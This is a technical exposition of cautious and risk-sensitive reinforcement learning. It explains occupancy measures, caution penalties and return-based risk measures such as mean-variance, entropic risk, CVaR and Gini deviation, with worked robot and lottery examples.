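# Caution in reinforcement learning: measuring risk on state-action occupancy

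## Returns, policies and occupancy measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to make decisions by acting in an environment and collecting numerical rewards. The usual aim is to collect as much reward as possible on average, but a delivery robot can have an excellent average on a route where it occasionally knocks somebody over. Researchers have mostly accounted for risk using the total reward, for instance by subtracting a multiple of its variance from its average. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*, Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020) proposed a wider notion of risk called *caution*, a penalty that depends on how often the agent visits each situation and what it does there. The penalty can reflect time spent in dangerous situations, distance from behaviour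 that people already trust, or unevenness in the rewards.

### The decision process

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in) and a set of actions. At each time step $t$, the agent is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$, receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and moves to a new state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A starting distribution $\mu$ gives the probability of each state at step 0. If the reward is random, $r(s,a)$ is its average.

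A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state. Deterministic policies are sufficient for ordinary reinforcement learning, but cautious objectives sometimes require randomized policies.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards in one run:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

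The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A small $\gamma$ makes the agent focus on immediate rewards, and a large one gives later rewards more weight, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. Without discounting, the sum of rewards in a task that never ends can be infinite, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

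The return differs from run to run because the transitions are random and the policy may be too. An agent that maximises only the expected return is risk-neutral.

### The occupancy measure

The return squeezes a whole run into one number. The occupancy measure keeps the record of where the agent was and what it did:

$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The probability on the right is the chance that the agent, following its policy, is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The sum adds these chances over all steps, giving later steps less weight, and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ scales the result so that the entries sum to 1.

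An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ has only one possible path. It begins in a start state, moves to a corridor at the next step, and then stays in a third state forever. The start state has occupancy $0.1 \times 1 = 0.10$, the corridor has $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, and the third state, where the agent stays from step 2 onwards, has $0.1 \times (0.81 + 0.729 + \dots) = 0.81$.

So $d(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. If all time steps counted equally, the third state would take up practically all of the agent's endless run. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) interprets the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ as a probability distribution over time steps, with earlier steps more likely. Then $d(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at a time step drawn from that distribution.

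The discount factor therefore affects any penalty on $d$. Visiting a dangerous state at step 50 adds about 0.0005 to that state's occupancy when $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 0.006 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A designer who picks a discount factor to make learning easier also decides, perhaps without meaning to, how much a distant danger counts.

Some authors leave out the factor $(1-\gamma)$ and work with $\lambda = d/(1-\gamma)$, which measures discounted visits instead of shares. On the path above, $\lambda$ is 1, 0.9 and 8.1, which sum to 10. Zhang and colleagues write most of their formulas in $\lambda$.

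### Why expected return is linear in the occupancy measure

The expected return depends on the policy only through $d$, and in the simplest possible way. Write the expected reward at step $t$ as a sum over all state-action pairs, then collect the terms for each pair:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}P(s_t=s,a_t=a)\,r(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

We can swap the order of the two sums because rewards are bounded and discounting makes the infinite sum converge. The last sum, usually written $\langle d,r\rangle$, multiplies each occupancy by its reward and adds the results. It is the average reward per step of discounted time.

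Suppose the reward is 0 in the start state, $-1$ in the corridor and 1 per step in the third state. Adding the discounted rewards along the path gives $-0.9 + 8.1 = 7.2$. Using the occupancy measure gives $\langle d,r\rangle = -0.09 + 0.81 = 0.72$, and dividing by 0.1 gives 7.2 again.

"Linear" means that if one occupancy measure is the average of two others, its expected return is the average of theirs. Danger exposure, which is the occupancy measure summed over a set of states marked as dangerous, is also linear, because it is a rescaled expected return for a reward of 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere.

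### Which occupancy measures are achievable

An optimiser that could choose $d$ freely would put all of it on the best-paying pair. The environment rules most such choices out. On the path above no policy can spend 90 per cent of its time in the corridor, since the agent passes through only once. The achievable occupancy measures are the non-negative ones that satisfy one equation for each state $s'$:

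$$\sum_{a} d(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

These are the flow constraints. *SPOT* (2025) describes the left side as the flow out of a state and the right side as the flow into it, which comes from runs that begin in the state and transitions from its predecessors. The transitions are multiplied by $\gamma$ because an arrival happens one step after the departure that caused it, so it is discounted once more. No runs begin in the corridor, and every departure from the start state leads there, so the corridor's equation is $0.09 = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.10$. The third state's equation is $0.81 = 0.9 \times (0.09 + 0.81)$, where the second term in the bracket accounts for the agent staying in that state. Adding up the equations for all states shows that $d$ must sum to 1, so this condition doesn't need a separate constraint.

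The flow constraints can also be derived from linear programming, the optimisation of a linear objective under linear constraints. Let $V(s)$ be the best expected return obtainable from state $s$. For every action $a$, $V(s)$ is at least $r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$, because taking $a$ and then acting optimally is one of the agent's options. The true values are the smallest numbers that satisfy all of these inequalities, so they can be found by minimising $(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)V(s)$ subject to one inequality per state-action pair, provided $\mu$ gives every state positive weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this formulation to Manne in 1960 and d'Epenoux in 1963.

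Every linear program has a dual, which is the problem of finding the best bound on the original objective that can be proved by adding up the constraints with non-negative weights. Here that means choosing a weight $d(s,a)$ for each inequality. The weighted sum gives a bound on the objective only if each $V(s')$ has the same coefficient in the sum as in the objective. The value $V(s')$ has coefficient 1 in the inequalities for actions in $s'$, $-\gamma P(s'\mid s,a)$ in the inequality for every pair $(s,a)$ that can lead to $s'$, and $(1-\gamma)\mu(s')$ in the objective. Equating the coefficients in the weighted sum and the objective gives the flow constraint for $s'$. The bound is $\langle d,r\rangle$, so the dual problem is to maximise $\langle d,r\rangle$ over achievable occupancy measures, which is the ordinary reinforcement learning problem written without an explicit policy.

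### Getting the policy back

The policy is easy to recover. In each state, look at how the occupancy divides among the actions:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d(s,a')}.$$

If a junction has occupancy 0.06 for turning left and 0.02 for turning right, the policy turns left there three times in four. Zhang and colleagues prove that an agent following the policy recovered from an occupancy measure has exactly that occupancy measure. Their proof multiplies each state's flow constraint by $\pi(a\mid s)$, which gives a system of linear equations for the occupancies of the state-action pairs. Its solution is the discounted sum of visit probabilities from the definition.

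The formula divides zero by zero at any state the agent never visits. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the policy can be anything at such states, since the agent cannot reach them. This is harmless in theory, but it can matter if the environment later changes or someone moves the robot to one of those states, because no penalty on $d$ influenced what the robot does there. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by starting runs from a uniform distribution, which gives every state some occupancy.

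The achievable occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. Its corners correspond to the deterministic policies. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at one or more corners, so a risk-neutral agent never needs to randomise.

### The cautious objective

A caution function $\rho$ takes an occupancy measure and returns a number, higher when the behaviour is riskier by whatever standard the designer has in mind. The cautious problem is to choose an achievable $d$ that solves

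$$\max_{d}\;\; \langle d,r\rangle - c\,\rho(d).$$

The caution weight $c$ sets how much expected return to give up for a lower caution value. At $c = 0$, the problem is risk-neutral. Zhang and colleagues write the objective with $\lambda$ instead of $d$, which makes the reward term $1/(1-\gamma)$ times larger. If the penalty has the same value in both versions, a weight of 1 in theirs corresponds to $c = 0.1$ here when $\gamma = 0.9$.

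If $\rho$ is linear, the cautious problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a different reward. A penalty on danger exposure, for example, subtracts $c$ from the reward in every dangerous state, and any ordinary algorithm can solve the resulting problem. The occupancy measure becomes useful when $\rho$ is curved. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) shows that problems with a curved (concave) objective in $d$ cannot in general be turned into ordinary ones by redefining the rewards. The cautious objective then belongs to a larger family that recent papers call general utility. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, lets the objective be a general function of the occupancy measure. Dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind much of ordinary reinforcement learning, no longer applies to such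 objectives.

Its replacement depends largely on whether $\rho$ is convex. A caution function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two occupancy measures is never higher than the same weighted average of its values at the two measures. If $\rho$ is convex, every local optimum of the cautious problem is also a global optimum, so a solver can stop once no small change to $d$ improves the objective.

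That guarantee holds for a search over occupancy measures but does not carry over to a search over policies. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) notes that an objective can be convex in the occupancy measure without being convex in the policy. For example, suppose an agent reaches a vault only by going forward at two junctions in a row. One policy always goes forward and another always leaves. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that goes forward half the time at each junction and reaches the vault in a quarter of runs. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy that reaches the vault in half of runs. It goes forward half the time at the first junction and always at the second, because only the first policy ever reaches the second junction.

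The difference matters most for large systems, where the policy is a neural network and $d$ has too many entries to list. Milosevic and Scherf observe that the map from network parameters to occupancy measures is highly non-convex whatever the objective, so training finds a local optimum at best. They find this somewhat reassuring, because the usual training methods already face that problem with ordinary rewards, and a smooth curved objective does not fundamentally change it. That seems right, but the non-convexity also means that a proof relying on convexity covers the small tabular problem and not the large network.

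### A robot and a wet floor

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a robot carries parcels across a building and chooses between two routes on each trip. The short route has a wet floor and earns a reward of 1. The long route is dry and earns 0.6 because it takes more time. The robot faces the same choice after each trip, so there is one state with two actions, and a policy can be described by a single number $p$, the share of trips on the wet route.

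With only one state, the flow constraint demands no more than that the two occupancies sum to 1. They are $d(\text{wet}) = p$ and $d(\text{dry}) = 1-p$, whatever the discount factor. The expected reward per step is

$$\langle d,r\rangle = 1\cdot p + 0.6\,(1-p) = 0.6 + 0.4p.$$

A risk-neutral robot sets $p = 1$ and takes the wet route every time. The robot can skid into people on wet floors, but the reward depends only on parcels and minutes, so further training on it will not teach the robot to avoid the water. Somebody has to mark the wet choice as dangerous, and the danger exposure is then $p$.

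A penalty of $c\,p$ is the linear case, and has the same effect as cutting the wet reward from 1 to $1-c$. The best policy is then all wet or all dry, with a tie at $c = 0.4$. With a convex penalty such as $c\,p^2$, each additional wet trip adds more to the penalty than the last. At $c = 0.4$ the objective $0.6 + 0.4p - 0.4p^2$ peaks at $p = 0.5$, so the robot does best by choosing the wet or dry route at random with equal probability. Its expected reward falls from 1 to 0.8 per step. Zhang and colleagues note that, in general, the optimal policy is not guaranteed to be deterministic once the penalty is nonlinear.

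## Mean-variance and other risk measures on the return

Return-based risk measures are an older and more common way to make an agent careful than occupancy penalties, which are fairly new. A return-based measure reduces the probability distribution of the return $G$ to a single number for the agent to maximise.

The best-known measure comes from finance. In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed choosing a portfolio by the mean and variance of its return. Researchers in reinforcement learning adopted the idea as the mean-variance objective:

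$$\mathbb{E}[G] - k\,\mathrm{Var}(G), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(G)=\mathbb{E}\big[(G-\mathbb{E}[G])^2\big].$$

The weight $k$ sets how much average return the agent gives up to reduce the variance by one unit.

### Failures of the mean-variance objective

Variance penalises returns above the mean as much as returns below it. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain return of 0 and a lottery that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. The lottery has mean 5 and variance 25, so it scores $5-25k$, while the certain return scores 0. If $k$ exceeds 0.2, the agent rejects the lottery even though it never pays less than the certain return.

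That threshold depends on the units. If every reward is ten times larger, the mean grows tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so the threshold drops to 0.02. Programmers often rescale rewards to make training more stable, but *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that rescaling can change which policy is optimal under this objective.

The objective is also time-inconsistent, which means that a plan can be optimal at the start but not later on. Suppose the payoff is 0 in half of all runs, and in the other half the agent chooses between 4 and 2. Let $k = 0.5$. A plan to take 4 has mean 2 and variance 4, so it scores 0. A plan to take 2 has mean 1 and variance 1, so it scores 0.5, and the agent plans to take 2. But once the agent reaches the choice, a payoff of 0 is no longer possible and neither option has any variance, so it prefers 4.

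Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) point out in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that an agent that has collected unexpectedly large rewards may seek losses later, because they bring its total back towards the average. In one of their examples, a coin toss pays 0 or 1, and the agent can then take another 1 or decline it. If it takes the extra 1 only after losing the toss, its total is always 1 and the variance is zero. This is the best policy if the variance must be zero, even though the agent gives up a free reward whenever it wins the toss.

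### How hard the problem is to solve

In the coin example, the agent has to remember what it has already won. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot use this information, so under the zero-variance rule it must avoid the toss and earn 0. Randomising can also raise the average return. Suppose one action pays 0 for certain, another has mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance of the return must not exceed 0.5. An agent that takes the risky action with probability 0.25 stays within the limit and earns 0.25 on average, but a deterministic agent must choose the action that pays 0.

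Mannor and Tsitsiklis consider problems with a finite number of steps in which the agent knows all the probabilities. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given mean return without exceeding a given variance. A fast algorithm for this question would also solve a very large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. It uses a decision process in which half of the runs end immediately with a total of 0. In the other half, the agent passes through one state for each number $r_i$ and collects either $+r_i$ or $-r_i$. The variance is zero only if these runs also total 0, which requires the numbers with a plus sign to have the same sum as those with a minus sign. With 3, 5 and 8, the agent can collect $3+5-8=0$. For hundreds of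 very large numbers, no known method always finds the answer in a reasonable time.

The difficulty depends partly on what information the policy can use. Mannor and Tsitsiklis have algorithms for policies that can use the rewards collected so far, and these are practical when the rewards are small whole numbers. For policies that can use only the time and the current state, the problem stays hard even when every reward is $-1$, 0 or 1. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that adding information to the state can restore time-consistency, but the enlarged state space is continuous and high-dimensional, which makes the computation intractable.

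Deep-learning methods adjust a neural network's parameters in small steps along the gradient of the objective, without seeking a guaranteed optimum. Variance is also difficult for these methods, because $\mathrm{Var}(G)=\mathbb{E}[G^2]-(\mathbb{E}[G])^2$ and the gradient of the squared mean is a product of two expectations. Luo and colleagues explain that an unbiased estimate of that product needs two separate sets of runs. The $\mathbb{E}[G^2]$ term also makes the gradient estimate very sensitive to the size of the returns.

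### Entropic risk

The alternatives can be compared using an agent who chooses between a sure 6 and a lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.95 and $-50$ with probability 0.05. The lottery has mean 7 and variance 171. A risk-neutral agent takes it, and so does a mean-variance agent if $k$ is below $1/171$, or about 0.006.

The entropic risk measure replaces the mean and variance with one formula:

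$$\rho_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta>0.$$

The exponential gives bad outcomes much more weight than good ones, and the difference grows with $\beta$. The logarithm converts the result back into units of return, so a guaranteed return of 6 has a value of 6. The sign convention for $\beta$ varies between papers. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (Liang and Luo, 2024) uses a negative $\beta$ for the cautious agent.

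At $\beta = 0.01$ the lottery is worth

$$-100\,\log\big(0.95\,e^{-0.1}+0.05\,e^{0.5}\big)\approx 5.97,$$

so the agent only just prefers the sure 6. At $\beta = 0.1$ the lottery is worth about $-20.5$.

For small $\beta$, the entropic value is approximately $\mathbb{E}[G]-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)$, so it behaves like the mean-variance objective with $k=\beta/2$. At $\beta=0.01$ the approximation gives 6.145, which is close to the true value but on the other side of 6. At $\beta=0.1$ it gives $-1.55$, far from the true value of $-20.5$, because variance alone doesn't show that the lottery's spread comes from a rare, very large loss.

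Entropic risk avoids the failure with the free lottery. Improving an outcome can only raise $\rho_\beta$, so the even-odds chance of 0 or 10 is worth more than 0 at every $\beta$, and about 0.69 at $\beta=1$. The agent that chooses between 4 and 2 is also consistent, because it prefers 4 both when it plans and when it reaches the choice.

The main drawback is that $\beta$ is difficult to set. It depends on the units, and our lottery fell from 5.97 to $-20.5$ over a tenfold change in $\beta$. A different way of writing the formula gives some sense of what a particular $\beta$ means:

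$$\rho_\beta(G)=\min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[G]+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution of outcomes, $Q$ is any alternative distribution, and $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$. The agent evaluates the lottery as if an opponent could change the probabilities but was penalized for every change. The worst $Q$ raises the probability of losing 50 from 0.05 to about 0.09 at $\beta=0.01$, and to about 0.96 at $\beta=0.1$. So $\beta=0.1$ is too high for a designer who would never plan around a 96 per cent chance of that loss.

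### CVaR, spectral measures and coherent risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return in the worst $\alpha$ fraction of runs. Let $F^{-1}(u)$ be the $u$-quantile of the return, the level that the return stays at or below in a fraction $u$ of runs. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

For our lottery, the worst 10 per cent of cases consists of the 5 per cent that pay $-50$ and another 5 per cent that pay 10. The CVaR at 10 per cent is their average, $-20$, so the agent takes the sure 6.

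CVaR is easy to explain to someone who has to approve a policy, and a change of units doesn't affect the choice of $\alpha$. But it doesn't depend on how good the outcomes above the tail are. At $\alpha = 5$ per cent, the lottery has a CVaR of $-50$ whether the good outcome pays 10 or 10,000. Estimating the tail also takes many runs, since at $\alpha = 10$ per cent only about one run in ten falls inside it.

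Spectral risk measures soften the cutoff by giving every quantile some weight:

$$\mathrm{SRM}_\phi(G)=\int_0^1 \phi(u)\,F^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

The weight function $\phi$ is non-negative, integrates to 1, and never increases with $u$, so worse outcomes get at least as much weight as better ones. CVaR is the special case with weight $1/\alpha$ up to $\alpha$ and zero beyond it. A weighted average of the mean and CVaR is also a spectral risk measure. With equal weights on the two and $\alpha=10$ per cent, our lottery is worth $0.5\times 7+0.5\times(-20)=-6.5$. Unlike CVaR, a spectral measure can give good outcomes some weight, but the designer has to choose a whole function instead of one number.

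CVaR and the spectral measures belong to the larger family of coherent risk measures. A coherent measure never assigns a higher value to a return that is lower in every case. Adding a sure bonus raises the value by the amount of the bonus, and doubling all the payoffs doubles the value. The value of the sum of two returns is at least the sum of their values, so the measure never penalizes spreading risk.

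Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that optimising a coherent measure is equivalent to optimising the worst case over a family of probability models. For CVaR at 10 per cent, the family contains every model that multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most ten. The worst such model raises the probability of losing 50 from 0.05 to 0.5, which gives a mean of $0.5\times10-0.5\times50=-20$, the same answer as before. They add that these worst-case problems can be difficult over many steps, except in some special cases.

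Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* that entropic risk isn't coherent. It fails the doubling condition. If we multiply our lottery's payoffs by ten and keep $\beta=0.01$, the value falls from 5.97 to about $-205$. This isn't necessarily a defect, since losing 500 may well be more than ten times as bad as losing 50.

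### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues keep the idea of subtracting a measure of spread from the mean, but replace variance with the Gini deviation. It is half the expected distance between two independent draws of the return:

$$\mathbb{D}[G]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|G_1-G_2|\,\big].$$

Squaring the distance inside the expectation would give the variance. Without the square, multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the Gini deviation by ten, so rescaling the rewards no longer changes the best policy. Two independent draws from our lottery differ by 60 with probability $2\times0.95\times0.05=0.095$ and are otherwise equal, so the Gini deviation is $0.5\times0.095\times60=2.85$. With a weight of 1 on the Gini deviation, the lottery is worth $7-2.85=4.15$.

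The Gini deviation can never exceed the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt3$. (Luo and colleagues print this inequality with the variance in place of the standard deviation, which cannot hold for every lottery because the two sides would scale differently.) Luo and colleagues also write the Gini deviation in terms of quantiles, as $\mathbb{D}[G]=\int_0^1(2u-1)F^{-1}(u)\,du$. Subtracting $k$ times this from the mean gives quantile $u$ the weight $1+k-2ku$. For $k$ up to 1, that weight is never negative, so the objective is a spectral risk measure and cannot reject a free lottery. For $k$ above 1, it can again reject one. At $k=1.5$, a one-in-ten chance of winning 10 is worth $1-1.5\times0.9=-0.35$.

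Luo and colleagues tested the objective in a maze with a short route and a safe route. Each move gave a reward of $-1$, except on one square of the short route, where the reward was $-15$, $-1$ or 13, with an average of $-1$. Two of the methods that penalise the variance of the return did worse when the researchers raised the goal reward from 20 to 40, and so did a third that had performed well at 20. The goal reward is certain, so the change added no risk to the safe route, but it made the squared returns larger and the gradient estimates less stable.

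In a simulated moon landing with heavy random noise added to the reward for landing on the right, the Gini method learned to favour the left and earned about as much reward as a risk-neutral method. The methods based on variance failed to learn a reasonable policy. But the Gini method has to collect a batch of runs before each update, 30 in the landing task and 50 in the maze, while some of the other methods update after every run or even every step.

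### The measures on one lottery

The table applies each measure to the lottery. The sure 6 is worth 6 in every row.

| Objective | Value of the lottery | Choice |
|---|---:|---|
| Expected return | 7 | lottery |
| Mean minus 0.005 × variance | 6.145 | lottery |
| Entropic risk, $\beta=0.01$ | 5.97 | sure 6 |
| Mean minus Gini deviation | 4.15 | sure 6 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 10% | −6.5 | sure 6 |
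| CVaR at 10% | −20 | sure 6 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta=0.1$ | −20.5 | sure 6 |

The settings matter at least as much as the choice of risk measure. Entropic risk, for example, appears both near the middle of the table and at the bottom, depending on its settings.

### Dynamic programming

Dynamic programming solves a long problem backwards, finding the best action at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. This works only if the option that is best once the agent reaches a state is also best when planning from the start.

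Liang and Luo trace this requirement to the independence property: an agent that prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportions. The mean-variance agent violates this property because it prefers a sure 4 to a sure 2, but prefers an even chance of 2 or 0 to an even chance of 4 or 0.

Entropic risk satisfies the property because exponentials turn sums into products. If the agent has already collected reward $x$, then $e^{-\beta(x+\text{rest})}=e^{-\beta x}\,e^{-\beta\,\text{rest}}$. The factor $e^{-\beta x}$ is the same for every action still available, so the past doesn't affect the choice.

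An agent that maximises the CVaR of its return can abandon its own plan partway through a run. Suppose the return is $-10$ in half of all runs, and in the other half the agent chooses between a sure 2 and an even chance of 0 or 10. At the start, CVaR at 75 per cent averages over all the runs at $-10$ and the worse half of the remaining runs. The sure 2 gives $(0.5\times(-10)+0.25\times2)/0.75=-6$ and the gamble gives about $-6.7$, so the agent plans to take the sure 2. If it recomputes CVaR when it reaches the choice, the gamble is worth $(0.5\times0+0.25\times10)/0.75\approx3.3$, which is more than 2, so it gambles.

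There is a way to keep the agent to its plan, using another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_z\Big\{z-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z-G,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed threshold $z$, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below $z$. In the example the best threshold is 2, and the gamble has an expected shortfall of 1 on arrival while the sure payment has none. The agent therefore takes the sure 2 as planned. In a longer problem, the state must also include the agent's total reward so far, which determines how much more it needs to reach $z$. Dynamic programming works on this larger state, but the algorithm still has to search for the best threshold.

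### Static and nested risk

All the calculations so far, except for the agent that starts afresh on arrival, use static risk: they apply the measure once to the return of the whole run. Nested risk applies it at every step to the reward plus the already risk-adjusted value of the future:

$$\rho\big(r_0+\gamma\,\rho(r_1+\gamma\,\rho(r_2+\cdots))\big).$$

Nested risk permits dynamic programming by construction, but it can be far more pessimistic. Suppose each of two steps independently costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise costs nothing, and leave out discounting. The static CVaR at 10 per cent is

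$$\frac{0.01\times(-20)+0.09\times(-10)}{0.1}=-11.$$

The nested version assumes a loss of 10 at the second step and then another at the first, giving $-20$. Over ten steps it gives $-100$, which occurs in one run out of ten billion.

For entropic risk without discounting, the static and nested values are the same. In the two-step example, both are about $-3.17$ at $\beta=0.1$. Discounting makes them differ because the static objective multiplies a reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which has the same effect as changing the risk parameter to $\beta\gamma^t$ for that reward. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, an agent choosing between our lottery and the sure 6 refuses the lottery through step 22 and accepts it from step 23 onwards.

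*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek T A and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best policy for the static objective may have to change over time. Nested entropic risk keeps $\beta$ constant and always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, which is much easier to learn. The two objectives can rank policies differently. When rewards are non-negative and every policy eventually finishes the task, the gap between their optimal values is at most proportional to $1-\gamma$. Bahrami and colleagues consider the two formulations not directly comparable and leave the choice to the application.

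Naskar and colleagues tried two algorithms for the nested objective on a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along one edge. The penalty was 1 for each move and 30 for a fall. The agent slipped with probability 0.02 in the row beside the cliff, 0.8 in the middle row and 0 in the top row. Risk-neutral learning led to the short route beside the cliff. With the risk parameter at 10, both algorithms learned safer routes further away.

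### A deep method for static spectral risk

As a shortcut, many deep-learning systems estimate the distribution of the remaining return and, at each step, choose the action with the best CVaR or other risk value. Moghimi and Ku (2025) argue in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* that this optimises neither the static nor the nested objective in general. The agent that gambled on arrival made this mistake.

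Their own method optimises the static measure directly. Moghimi and Ku published the journal version in *Expert Systems With Applications* in March 2026. It uses an actor-critic design, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions while another, the critic, estimates their results. The critic estimates quantiles of the return instead of just its mean. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The algorithm takes the critic's estimate of the return distribution from the start of a run and computes a concave function $h$, which plays the same role as the threshold in the CVaR formula.
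2. It keeps $h$ fixed and trains the actor to maximise $\mathbb{E}[h(G)]$. The networks receive the discounted reward so far and the current discount factor $\gamma^t$ as extra inputs, so they can relate the remaining rewards to the return of the whole run.

For small problems with finitely many states, Moghimi and Ku prove that the objective never gets worse from one round to the next and that its values converge. The proof doesn't cover large neural networks.

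They tested the method on a simulator of HIV treatment, where the agent sets the doses of two drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days. The objective gave a weight of 0.4 to the mean and 0.6 to CVaR at 10 per cent. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100, their best version averaged 100.3, with a CVaR of 53.8. A competing method that reapplied the same risk measure at every step averaged 87.9, with a CVaR of 30.8.

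These two methods also use different underlying learning algorithms, so we can't credit the whole gap to static risk. A test on a simulated running robot gives a fairer comparison because it ran the same algorithm (TD3) with and without the risk measure. The risk measure raised the mean from 82.2 to 97.7 and the CVaR at 20 per cent from 76.4 to 93.3. Whenever the robot ran too fast, it received a penalty of 70 with probability 0.1, an average loss of 7 per step, so avoiding the penalty can improve the mean as well as the tail.

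The method did worse on a hopping robot when it learned from a fixed dataset. Adding the risk measure to the offline version of TD3 reduced the mean from 68.3 to 54.2 and the CVaR from 56.6 to 43.4. Moghimi and Ku suggest that noisy estimates of the low quantiles may be responsible, since few samples fall there.

The portfolio experiment shows a similar weakness. On market data not used in training, the risk-neutral method had a CVaR of 0.8. Training on CVaR alone raised this to 33.2, but the standard deviation across training runs was 40.6. A user who trains the system once could easily get a policy that is no safer than the risk-neutral one.

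### What entropic risk costs to learn

Entropic risk needs no running total, but it can require an enormous amount of data. Bahrami and colleagues study the nested version for an agent with a simulator that can sample any state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows as $e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}$, apart from factors that grow more slowly. The best earlier guarantee grew as $e^{2\beta/(1-\gamma)}$. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the exponential factor falls from about 485 million to about 22,000.

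The exponent is $\beta$ times the largest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is already about $10^{43}$. No algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case, because the known lower bound contains the same exponential.

Our lottery shows why learning takes so many samples when rare events matter. At $\beta=0.1$, a certain payoff of 10 is worth 10, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting $-50$ instead reduces the value to about 6.6. A learner that has sampled the lottery a few hundred times will probably not have seen the loss, and will then estimate the value at 10, about 50% too high.

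*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves that the exponential is also unavoidable when learning from a fixed dataset. The amount of data required also depends on how well the dataset covers the optimal policy's occupancy measure. Liang and Luo had found the same kind of growth for episodes of fixed length $H$, where their bound on the total reward-equivalent loss during learning contains $e^{|\beta|H}$.

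Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, study undiscounted tasks that never end, where the agent minimises a risk-adjusted average cost per step. They give what they believe are the first finite-time guarantees for learning this objective without a model of the environment. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples, but the constants in these guarantees depend on the problem and may be large.

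### Dangers outside the reward

In all of these experiments, the reward was designed to include the danger. The cliff carried a penalty of 30, the running robot received a random penalty, and the risky side of the landing area had a noisy reward. The risk measures could then change how the agent weighed those rewards.

These measures don't help the delivery robot from the previous section, because skidding into somebody doesn't change its reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, its return is exactly 10 if it always takes the wet route and 6 if it always takes the dry one. Both returns have zero variance and Gini deviation, and their entropic, CVaR and spectral values are also 10 and 6. The robot therefore takes the wet route under every measure in this section, whatever the values of $k$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$.

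## Four kinds of caution function

The delivery robot's reward leaves out the danger of the wet floor, but its occupancy measure shows how often it goes there. Zhang and colleagues use a caution function to penalise the occupancy measure directly.

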